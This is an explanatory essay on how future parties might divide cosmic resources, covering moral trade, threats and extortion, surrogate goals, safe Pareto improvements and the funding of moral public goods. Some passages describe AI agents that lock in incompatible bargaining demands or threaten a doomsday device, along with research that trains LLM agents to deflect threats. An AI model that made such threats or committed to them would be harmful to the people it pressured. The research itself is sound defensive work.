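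### Bargaining before or after people get rich

The same two people can reach very different settlements depending on when they bargain. Quentin, for example, gets 100 points from a good life in one planetary system and would get one more point from owning every galaxy, or half a point from owning half of them. Economists call such preferences quasilinear, because they level off for some goods and stay linear for others. He bargains with L, who values only galaxies, and values them linearly.

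If they bargain while both are still poor, and both get nothing if talks fail, Nash's rule maximises (100 + *x*)(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of the galaxies that Quentin gets beyond his planetary system. This product is largest when *x* is zero, so Quentin gets 100 of his 101 possible points and L gets nearly everything.

Now suppose economic growth has already given Quentin his good life, which he will keep whatever happens in the talks. He can gain only *x*, so Nash's rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*) and gives him half of the universe. His score rises from 100 to 100.5, and L's falls from nearly 1 to 0.5.

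Quentin therefore has only a weak reason to wait. If waiting carries even a half per cent risk of losing the good life, he does better to settle early. L has a strong reason to settle as soon as possible.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another advantage of early bargains in a footnote. Nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people might now accept a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew whom it favoured. But Quentin may also bargain too early, giving up the galaxies while he thinks they hardly matter and later discovering that he wants them for reasons he considers important.

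### When people mind what others do

Dividing space works best if each party ignores what happens in the others' territory. Suppose a satiable party S loses half of its maximum value if the linear party L uses a method that S finds abhorrent, such as running computations that suffer. In an even race without a deal, S gets 1 if it wins and −0.5 if L wins, so its expected value is 0.25. S considers the −0.5 outcome worse than extinction.

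If L has another method that is 95 per cent as productive, the two can agree that S gets its star and L uses only that method. S then gets 1 and L gets 0.95. L would accept any method more than half as productive, since the race gives it only 0.5. The deal also works if each party already owns half, because S now has a reason to hand over its surplus.

Two linear parties that object to how the other uses resources do worse. Suppose each party loses half as much value from a galaxy the other uses as it gains from one of its own. An even split then gives each party 0.5 minus 0.25, or 0.25, of its maximum value. If both switch to methods that are 80 per cent as productive and that the other doesn't mind, each gets 0.4, which is better but still far from the maximum.

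If the rival's use of a galaxy does *b* times as much harm as one's own use does good, and the inoffensive method is *s* times as productive as the current one, both parties gain by switching to it whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *b*. When *b* is greater than 1, both would rather leave the galaxies empty than split them and carry on as before.

A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* argued that the essay avoided this problem. The commenter thought no compromise was possible between someone who sees nature as a "hell-pit" of suffering and someone who thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI is torture. The commenter also doubted that a war over values would end in a tidy division, since the winner would probably take everything.

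The essay's author replied that people who object to suffering in nature usually care about the total amount of it, so they should care far more about billions of distant galaxies than about Earth. They could leave Earth's wilderness alone in return for a say over the rest. This answer seems right for someone like Tomasik, who could prevent much more suffering elsewhere. It fails if the nature lovers also want wilderness on other planets, or if someone can't bear any suffering on Earth. The author had no good answer for the second case, but thought it rare.

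The author considered contested holy places a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Both groups may want very few resources, but they want the same piece of ground, and no number of planets would replace it. Abundance does not settle such disputes, and a survey of settlers and refugees by Ginges and colleagues suggests that offers of compensation could make them worse.

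Differences over who should run the future might be easier to settle. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes people who want the future to stay recognisably human and others who want it to be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. He thinks the two sides might be able to trade. If the first group only wants a lasting human civilisation of its own, each side can have its own territory. If it wants humans to be in charge everywhere, the two sides are competing for control of the same territory.

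*Stratified Utopia* estimates about a 5 per cent chance of an outcome like the one it describes, by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to whoever values them most (75 per cent), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50 per cent), that the two still favour different resources by then (45 per cent), and that the division lasts (30 per cent). A commenter objected that the argument started from an attractive future and worked backwards, and the author agreed that this was a fair criticism.

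### Majorities and rulers

A majority can also destroy the gains from trade by banning what it doesn't value. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most rich countries have made it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value much but a minority values highly. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a summary of their essay, they suggest that for a hedonist, these laws may ban the best goods money can buy.

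Suppose 60 per cent of people find hedonium slightly distasteful and would give up a thousandth of their value to be rid of it, while the other 40 per cent value only hedonium. A simple vote would ban hedonium, because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares. If the minority could trade for permission, it would offer the majority more than that thousandth, and both groups would do better than under the ban. People might also vote to show which group they belong to, with little thought for the result.

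MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if only a few people hold power, they are less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views. A commenter on the summary noted that a small group drawn at random could also contain an unusually large share of people with good values. Choosing fewer people makes that share more variable without changing its average. MacAskill agreed, and said that the argument relies on trade, which makes the first few per cent of power worth more than the rest.

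Suppose 1 per cent of people hold the best values, and trade lets them achieve 10 per cent of what they could with complete control. If everyone shares power, the future is worth 0.1 by their standards, where 1 is its value under their complete control. If one person chosen at random rules alone, there is a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 1, so the expected value is 0.01. But if their values are linear in resources and trade gains them nothing, sharing power is also worth 0.01, and so is no better than rule by a random person.

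Moorhouse suggested that having more parties might help even those with linear values, because each would have more chances to trade, though he hadn't thought this through. He also warned that on many views bad things matter more than good ones, and more actors could produce more of both.

However, a ruler is unlikely to be a random person. In February 2026 MacAskill told podcast host Robert Wiblin that people who gain total power tend to be worse than average, and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. He also thought that rulers reflect less on their values because nobody around them argues back. But he acknowledged that a single powerful actor might be better able to stop others from building a dangerous superintelligence or biological weapons.

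MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everyone should try to gain as much power as possible, even if people's values differ this much and trade helps so little. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, nobody else's values will ever converge on yours, and trade lets you achieve a hundred-millionth of what you could with total control. Increasing your power a hundredfold would then improve the future by about one part in a million. They think you could probably do more good than that by spending your life making the future go better for everyone, if people's values do tend to converge. They add that this argument doesn't work for someone who is already extremely powerful.

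### MacAskill's estimates

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after first coming across some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent, after analysing them in more depth.

The figure is an average, so it doesn't mean he expects most futures to reach 5 per cent. A small chance of a mostly-great future could account for nearly all the value.

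MacAskill is more confident that the figure is above 1 per cent than he is in the range. In the summary, he calls it "comfortably above 1%", at least if one sets aside s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). He calls this exclusion a big caveat, and it leaves out much of the harm that threats could do. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the essay contains no calculation for it.

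The estimate matters for what people should work on now. In one of the essay's examples, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and the future is worth 10 per cent of its potential if humanity survives, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing the risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that more is at stake in improving the future than in preventing extinction, though how much anyone can do about either is a separate question.

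## Threats and how they reduce the gains

A threat is a commitment to make things worse by another party's values unless that party makes concessions. Refusing a threat can therefore leave someone much worse off than if it had never been made, whereas refusing a trade leaves them as well off as if nobody had offered it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all.

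Suppose Bob owns ten galaxies, each worth 1 to him. Alice threatens to do something as bad for him as losing eight of them unless he gives her five. If he gives in, he is left with a value of 5. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he is left with 2. If Alice had never existed, he would have 10.

Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something she could easily provide. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats, because she can usually put more pressure on him for the same sacrifice by threatening to cause harm directly.

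A trade and a threat can look the same. Suppose the satiable party S gives its surplus galaxies to the linear party L, and in return L stops running computations that suffer. This is a trade if L was running them because they are more productive, but extortion if L started running them only to get S to hand over the galaxies. To tell which it is, S has to know what L would have done anyway, and that requires the kind of trust that Ord found hardest to establish.

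Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied it in depth either.

### How few threats it takes

Suppose the future is worth 1 if people use all resources well. Now suppose they use 99 per cent well and spend the other 1 per cent on carrying out threats in the worst possible way. If bads weigh the same as goods, the future is still worth 0.98. If bads weigh 200 times as much, the resources used well add 0.99 and the threats subtract 2, so the future is worth −1.01, which is worse than extinction.

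| Weight of bads compared with goods | Value if threats use 1% of resources | Share that makes the future less than half as good | Share that makes it no better than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 200 | −1.01 | 0.25% | 0.5% |

MacAskill estimates that bads should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, and at those weights 1 per cent would do limited damage. But suffering might take fewer resources to produce than happiness. If it took a twentieth as much, a weight of 10 would in effect become 200.

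Threats that people probably won't carry out can still cancel the gains from a deal. For example, compromise could double a linear party's expected value from 0.5 to 1, but a one-in-four chance that bargaining leads to the worst case in the table would bring it back to about 0.5.

The damage is greater for views that count goods and bads separately and put a low limit on each. One star's worth of suffering can halve the value of the future, and suffering at 1 per cent of the reachable stars would remove nearly all of it, even if bads get no more weight than goods.

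Under joint counting, the future scores better as long as bads are not weighted too heavily. With the same limits and a weight of 98, the goods outweigh the bads by the equivalent of 10²⁰ stars, so the future scores almost 1. With a weight of 100, the bads outweigh the goods by the same amount, and the future scores almost as badly as possible.

### Which moral views still do well

For each type of moral view, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future if that view were correct. They ask this once assuming that people can prevent threats that destroy value, and once assuming that carrying out such threats takes up a small but meaningful share of resources.

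| Type of view | Without such threats | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Limited goods, joint count, bads not very heavy | Likely | Likely |
| Limited goods, joint count, heavy bads | Likely | Unlikely |
| Limited goods, separate count, bads limited to a similar degree | Likely | Unlikely, with a value of zero at most |
| Limited goods, separate count, bads unlimited or with a much larger limit | Likely | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction |
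| Unlimited goods, bads not very heavy | Unlikely, unless other common views happen to want compatible things | The same |
| Unlimited goods, heavy bads | Unlikely, unless other common views happen to want compatible things | Unlikely |

Only one type of view in the table can expect a mostly-great future whether or not people carry out threats. The middle column seems to overstate the prospects of views with a separate count, since threats are not the only likely source of suffering.

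The last column depends on how often people carry out threats, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate. People don't need to carry out a threat that works. They carry out threats when somebody has miscalculated, or to make their future threats believable. Superintelligent advisers might make miscalculation rarer, though they might also find more opportunities for extortion.

### Who has most to lose

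A satiable party can be very vulnerable to threats if it cares strongly about what happens elsewhere. Suppose S owns 90 per cent of the galaxies, needs one planetary system, and would lose half its value if anyone created one star's worth of suffering. L can threaten to do that using only one star. S will hand over everything it doesn't need, which is no loss to it. But if a third party then makes the same threat, S has only its planetary system left to offer, and it would give up almost half of that to prevent the suffering. S would have been safer if it had kept some of its surplus.

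Linear parties have more to lose by giving in to threats. Suppose a total utilitarian for whom bads weigh 100 times as much as goods owns 99 per cent of all resources, and someone else owns the other 1 per cent and threatens to fill it with suffering. That would cancel all the good the utilitarian could do, so the utilitarian would rather give up nearly everything than see the threat carried out. If bads weighed only 10 times as much, the other party could demand up to about a tenth of all resources.

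The utilitarian could threaten the other party in return, but might think that wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with the correct moral views may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

### Refusing to give in

Nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to refuse, unless they want to impress someone else. But this deters a threatener only if she is very sure of the refusal. If Alice threatens to make animals suffer unless Bob gives her a thousand galaxies, and carrying out the threat would use up one galaxy, it is worth trying whenever she sees more than about a 0.1 per cent chance that Bob will give in. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer.

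Tobias Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a policy of never giving in to threats could also provoke threateners. The policy makes them worse off, so they may punish those who adopt it to discourage others from doing the same. They would target whatever the refuser cares about most. Baumann thinks firm refusal might still be worthwhile.

Advanced AI systems may be able to make commitments that nobody doubts, for example by handing a negotiation to another AI whose instructions the other side can inspect. This makes refusal more believable, but it also lets both sides commit to incompatible demands. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may be locked in before either finds out. They could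 promise to back down if their demands clash, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

An AI could also refuse to find out what the other has committed to, so that nobody can gain by committing first. DiGiovanni points out in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that the other side might do the same. Each would then choose its demands without knowing the other's, hoping that they were compatible.

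### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann proposes making threats less harmful instead of trying to stop them. Bob could add to his own goals, or to those of an AI that bargains for him, a strong "surrogate goal" of preventing something meaningless, such as the creation of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. Alice can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to hurt animals. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, his original values lose nothing, so he has 10 instead of 2. If he pays, he still has only 5, so surrogate goals don't protect against extortion.

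Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the centre's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

The sphere has to be about as useful to Alice as the original threat. If it were less useful, she would go on threatening animals, and if it were more useful, Bob would attract more threats. If Bob minds only one size of sphere, Alice has no way to raise the stakes, so she might threaten the animals as well. Baumann suggests that Bob should mind larger spheres more, so that Alice can raise the stakes by making the sphere bigger.

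Alice also has to believe that Bob really cares about spheres. Once he cares about them, he has a reason to hide it, so he should announce the change before making it. If she doesn't believe him, she will threaten the animals and he will be no worse off than before. Advanced AI could help, since Alice might be able to inspect or simulate the AI that bargains for Bob. Baumann's later post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two main obstacles, because the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

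A threat against animals puts pressure on everyone who cares about them at once. If each of these people has a different surrogate goal, the threatener may find it easier to keep threatening the animals. To prevent this, the people who care about animals would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, and Baumann sees no obvious way to do so.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to give AI agents a surrogate goal. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. With the surrogate goal, Bob's agent should respond the same way if the rival threatens to burn the $100 instead. Carrying out either threat would cost the rival $100, but Bob would lose nothing if the rival burned the money.

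Researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared four ways of getting a language model to respond to both threats alike. Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much less well than further training on examples. A three-step method did about as well as training. In the first prompt, the model checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrites that threat as the corresponding ordinary threat, and in the third, it responds to the ordinary threat. The third prompt leaves out the threat to burn money, so the model can't reason that burning money would be harmless.

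The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, while training and simple prompting sometimes changed the models' behaviour a lot in other situations. The tests show that an agent can be made to treat the two kinds of threat alike, but not whether real threateners would choose the harmless one. The fine-tuning experiments also used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

### Making conflict less destructive

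Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced. They ask whether people who send representatives to bargain for them can change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is sure to end up at least as well off as under the original instructions, without having to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second player 0. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so nobody expects the second player to concede.

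| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to act according to the result. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 points. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they both dare and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve.

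Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither ends up worse off by switching, and one or both may gain. They can switch without agreeing on who would have won, whereas a compromise such as a coin toss would fail if each expected the other to swerve.

Safe Pareto improvements are possible in more games if the players can also destroy some of their own payoffs, pay each other, or make bets with outsiders. Outside bets make them possible in almost any game except constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that these methods, especially payments, made improvements more frequent and larger in randomly generated games. Those games may not resemble negotiations over galaxies, but a threat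 to waste resources on suffering is far from constant-sum, so some of the loss should be avoidable.

Two AIs could apply the same principle by agreeing that, if their talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They could keep these demands but agree to fight for control without the device if the demands clash. The fight could still be terrible, but it would leave something for the winner.

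An agreement of this kind could encourage both sides to demand more, since failure would be less harmful. DiGiovanni suggests that each side should take part only if refusing would not change the other's demands. This may not be enough, because a party that expects the other to take part might demand 60 per cent and keep to that demand even if the other refuses. Had it expected a refusal, it might have asked for 50.

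The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes conditions under which they would choose the same one, and nobody would end up worse off than by giving in completely to the other's demands. That would spare Bob the worst outcome, in which he refuses and the animals suffer, but he could still lose all his galaxies if Alice demanded them. The result also assumes that the parties commit independently and can check what each would have done if the other had acted differently.

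Early mistakes could rule out these agreements. In DiGiovanni's example, a developer makes a sensible-sounding rule that an AI can't change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on this.

### Laws against threats

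Extortion is already a crime in most countries, and courts often refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress. But the law allows some ways of using another person's distress to get something. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he'll be sad without it, even if his sadness upsets her. They suspect it would be very hard to draw an objective line that excluded all threats that destroy value.

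One way around this would be to ban the harm itself. An AI enforcer could check whether a galaxy contains suffering without working out why someone caused it. This would work for harms that nearly everyone recognises, but people with unusual values might mind things that others consider harmless or good. If the law banned whatever anyone objected to, people would have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

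MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that all parties would accept such a law and keep to it. Someone who expects to profit from threats has a reason to refuse, or to demand payment for agreeing, which would itself be a kind of extortion. The best time to agree may be early, as with the insurance deals, when nobody knows who will be able to threaten whom. Later, the law would need AI enforcers like those proposed for space probes, and people would have to trust the enforcers not to make threats.

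Lawmakers might be able to compare sets of rules without predicting exactly how people would bargain under each. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends safe Pareto improvements to cases where an outsider chooses the game that others will play. Sometimes the outsider can show that one game will always turn out better than another, however the players end up playing each. A rule that made every possible conflict less destructive, without changing anyone's reasons for starting one, could be shown to be better in this way.

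Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this takes considerable resources. How much a party would give up to prevent them depends on its values. Suppose that enforcement takes 5 per cent of all resources and prevents threats that would otherwise use 1 per cent. For a linear party that gives bads ten times the weight of goods, the future is worth 0.95 with enforcement and 0.89 without it, so the party would support enforcement. For a linear party that gives them equal weight, the future is worth 0.95 with enforcement and 0.98 without it, so the party would oppose it. A satiable party with a large surplus could provide the resources for enforcement at almost no loss to itself, and it may also be the party that most needs the protection.

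## Funding what many people value a little, 2026

If one party pays to stop threats, everyone else is safer too, so each party would rather somebody else paid. Economists call this a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) extends the idea to things people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in countries they will never visit. Forethought thinks joint funding of such goods could help people with linear values far more than hybrid goods can, since a hybrid has to be close to ideal for every party at once.

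### A million owners of one galaxy each

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulated copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Forethought calls the best such consensus good "consensium". Each owner values both uses linearly, and values a galaxy of her own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the consensus good.

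If the owners decide separately, they all make copies, and each gets a value of 1. If all million switch to the consensus good, each gets only a thousandth as much value from her own galaxy, but she also values the consensus good in everyone else's, so the million galaxies together are worth 1,000 to her.

If N owners each value their own copies *r* times as much as the consensus good, switching to the consensus good multiplies everyone's value by N/*r*. When *r* is 1,000, a thousand owners would only break even, and each additional owner makes the deal better for the rest. Even someone who isn't generous can benefit. Among a million owners, a person who values her own copies 100,000 times as much as the consensus good still gains tenfold.

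Each owner's gain is small compared with the best she could have had. A million galaxies full of her own copies would be worth 1,000,000 to her, so the deal brings her to a tenth of one per cent of her maximum. Under the Milky Way division, both groups come very close to their maximum. Someone who cares only about the consensus good gains the most from the million owners' deal. Because a million mostly selfish people each care a little about that good, the future goes from almost worthless to about as good as it could be by that person's standards.

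### Nobles, peasants and taxes

The economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) contains the earliest account of the underlying problem that Forethought knows of. The sight of poverty distressed Friedman, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought people might all be willing to give, provided everyone else did. Public pressure can bring that about in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

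Hochman and Rodgers turned this into a theory of taxation in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). Economists at the time mostly treated redistribution as a question of fairness and assumed that taxpayers gained nothing from it. Hochman and Rodgers imagined Mutt, who earns $10,000 a year, and Jeff, who earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, moving some money from Mutt to Jeff can make both better off, and we can see this without comparing Mutt's happiness with Jeff's.

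Two people could arrange this privately. In a large population, each person can leave the giving to others, which economists call free-riding. Hochman and Rodgers suggested that free-riding might be the reason governments exist, with people who want the result voting to make themselves pay. In one example, five people earn from $1,000 to $5,000, and each wants to give each poorer person 5 per cent of the gap between their incomes. The richest pays $500, the poorest receives $500, and the tax rate on each extra dollar rises with income from 5 to 20 per cent. The example assumes that everyone has the same tastes and that nobody can dodge the tax.

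*The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, describes how the economist James Buchanan, a colleague of its originators, at first argued for even more redistribution but had largely abandoned the approach by the mid-1970s. Still, the theory can work even if people care very little about others. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, considers people who weigh a stranger's wellbeing at 0.00001 of their own. If a dollar does a poor person ten times as much good as it does a taxpayer, a tax can leave such people better off by their own standards once about 11,000 of them pay it.

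Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020) gave these goods their name. It describes a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But the noble gives each peasant only a millionth of the weight he gives himself, so giving the dollar away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, and no noble gives. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, they get $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar he lost.

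A commenter on *Moral public goods* calculated that the nobles would accept a tax of up to 90 per cent, the rate at which they are no better off than with no tax. They would most prefer a rate of 45 per cent, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes.

Another commenter doubted that many people are charitable enough to support such a tax but not charitable enough to give anything themselves. That range is wide, though. A noble who cared almost 100 times as much about the peasants would still give nothing, and one who cared a little more than a tenth as much would still support a small tax. The most and least generous people in the range differ by a factor of 1,000, the number of nobles. In a country with 100 million taxpayers, the factor could be 100 million.

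A further comment is harder to answer. Its author argued that if people really wanted a world without extreme poverty, governments would try much harder to coordinate on it, so perhaps donors mainly want to be seen as good, even if only by themselves. Forethought classes the warm feeling of having helped as a private good, since only those who pay enjoy it. People who want that feeling have little reason to join a million others in funding something they will never see. Forethought's argument depends on donors caring about what actually happens in distant galaxies.

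### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's fuller model adds ordinary needs. Each person can buy basics (such as food and shelter), copies of herself, or the consensus good, all at the same price. Her value is √*x* + 0.025*y* + 5 × 10⁻¹²*g*, where *x* is her spending on basics, *y* is her spending on copies, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the consensus good. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000.

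An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to her value. This falls as she buys more, and at $400 it reaches 0.025, which is what a dollar of copies adds, so beyond that she buys copies. A dollar of the consensus good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², a five-billionth as much as a dollar of copies. So if everyone decides separately, each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. A single ruler who owned all the money would also spend $400 on basics and the rest on copies.

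Now suppose all ten billion people agree to match each other's spending on the consensus good. Each dollar a person contributes then comes with $10 billion of total spending, which is worth 0.05 to her. That is twice what she gets from a dollar spent on copies, so nobody buys copies any more. It is also more than she gets from another dollar of basics once she has spent $100 on them.

| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Consensus good | Value |
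|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing | 2.5 trillion for the ruler |
| Ten billion owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing | 260 each |
| Ten billion owners, together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion | 505 each |

Following a suggestion by Ord, Forethought describes this as a discount of 99.99999999 per cent on the consensus good. The size of the discount depends on how many people take part. With four billion owners, a matched dollar would be worth 0.02 to each, less than a dollar of copies, so they would keep making copies even if they could coordinate. This outcome depends on the number of owners and how much more they value the copies, not on their total wealth.

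Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value their idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as the consensus good, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. It therefore sees a reason to spread power among thousands, millions or even billions of people. MacAskill's argument for sharing power had relied on gains from trade, which seemed small when everyone's values were linear. The consensus good makes those gains large again, but only if people can coordinate. If they can't, spreading power among ten billion people produces no more of the good than a dictator would.

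The model also assumes that selfish wants can be linear in resources. The reply to the AI 2040 scenario, *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, supports this with Bostrom's point that more resources could give a digital mind an almost proportionally longer life.

### Why people would hold back

Everyone in the model is better off when all contribute, but each person would be even better off if all the others contributed and she didn't. She would get 260 from spending her own $10,000 as before and 495 from what the others spend on the consensus good, for a total of 755, compared with 505 for those who contribute. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and each person gets 260.

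Some public goods avoid this problem because their providers can exclude people who don't pay. Harbour fees may once have funded lighthouses, since ships had to enter the harbour to benefit fully from the light. But providers have no similar way to charge people for knowing that a distant galaxy is full of happy people.

Forethought estimates that social pressure works in groups of hundreds or perhaps thousands, which is far too few for ratios in the millions. Norms also develop without a plan, so a community may end up enforcing something other than the consensus good, or punishing people too harshly, and then find the norm hard to renegotiate.

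Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts would do better, because superintelligent AI could make deals easy to arrange and promises easy to believe. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract needs the signature of everyone who values the good, nobody can free-ride, because the deal fails if anyone doesn't sign. But this means it also fails if one person refuses out of stubbornness, or if the organisers misjudge what one person wants.

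Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent brings back the temptation to free-ride. Suppose 1,000 people value a dollar of the consensus good at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves, and a contract will collect $1 from each signer if at least 900 sign. The $900 is worth $9 to each person. Signing makes someone $8 better off if exactly 899 others sign, and about $1 worse off if 900 or more do. Otherwise it changes nothing. If everyone signs with the same probability, the only one above zero at which nobody can gain by changing her own odds is about 89.5 per cent. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time.

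Larger groups do better, but only if the gains are enormous. If 100 million people value the good a thousandth as much as their own copies, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it a hundred-thousandth as much, it succeeds one time in 100,000, even though each signer would get $900 worth of value for $1 if it did. These odds come from a harsh version of the contract, in which people decide once, without talking to each other, and any money collected above the threshold is wasted.

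Forethought doubts that cleverer contracts would solve the problem. Some designs pay signers a small sum if the contract fails, but people are tempted not to sign because they hope it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which tops up private donations, needs an outside source of money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, for some classes of one-off schemes, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, may be the most promising, but Forethought has looked at them less closely.

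Advanced technology could also create a new way to free-ride. Someone who expects an organiser to offer her a contract could alter her own mind to stop caring about the good. The organiser would then leave her out, and the others would fund what she originally wanted. If everybody did this, no one would be left to sign. The organiser could announce in advance that the contract will include everyone who ever cared, but then organisers and free riders would race to commit first, like the bargaining AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent.

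For these reasons, Forethought prefers to spread power widely and let one government, or a fairly small number of them, tax people for the consensus goods they vote for. Such a government could also pay to protect everyone from galaxy-scale dangers. Forethought advises against millions of independent territories and against a libertarian order in which nobody can compel anyone else to pay. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that democratic institutions can keep supplying public goods in the far future, and recommends adapting them rather than inventing radically new ones.

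Forethought acknowledges that taxation is a crude way to fund shared goods. It takes money from people who don't want the good, and a minority's favourite causes may get nothing. Voters with the power to tax would probably also have the power to ban, and hedonists whose neighbours find hedonium distasteful could lose more through bans than they gain from shared funding. Forethought would prefer a system that let any group pool money for what it values without charging anyone else, if someone could design one that free riders didn't undermine.

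### What people would choose to fund

Even perfect coordination might not fund the thing that most people value. Suppose a tenth of ten billion people are nationalists of the same country. Each values a unit of resources at 1 if it makes copies of herself, 0.01 if it benefits her nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to the consensus good. If all the nationalists give one unit each to their nation, it receives a billion units, worth 10 million to each of them. If everyone in the world gives one unit each to the consensus good, it receives ten billion units, worth only 1 million to each nationalist.

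She would join the world only if she valued the consensus good more than a tenth as much as the national one, because the world has ten times as many people. In general, people multiply each coalition's size by the value they place on what it funds, and prefer the coalition with the larger result. If the other nine billion people belonged to nine similar nations, all ten nations would fund their own goods and the consensus good would get nothing. How bad that would be depends on what they built. Someone who wants happy people anywhere would lose little if each nation filled its galaxies with happy compatriots, but a great deal if it filled them with flags.

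Forethought describes a range of goods, from copies of oneself, to societies of one's own nation, to minds like ours, to whatever is objectively best. Coordination moves spending toward what is objectively best, but may stop well short of it. If only humans and their AIs take part, they may fund happy humans even if other kinds of minds could get far more value from the same matter.

Some shared causes are worthless or harmful. Many people might want to punish wrongdoers savagely, or to leave vast stretches of space as nature reserves. Someone who finds the punishment terrible and the reserves pointless might have preferred everyone to go on making copies. Forethought doesn't expect this to be the main effect, because few people's values are directly opposed. It also warns that a group with a shared goal is easier to threaten, because there is a single thing to attack. It doubts that threats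 would leave the group worse off overall, but a member who gives bad outcomes very heavy weight might bear most of the risk and get few of the benefits.

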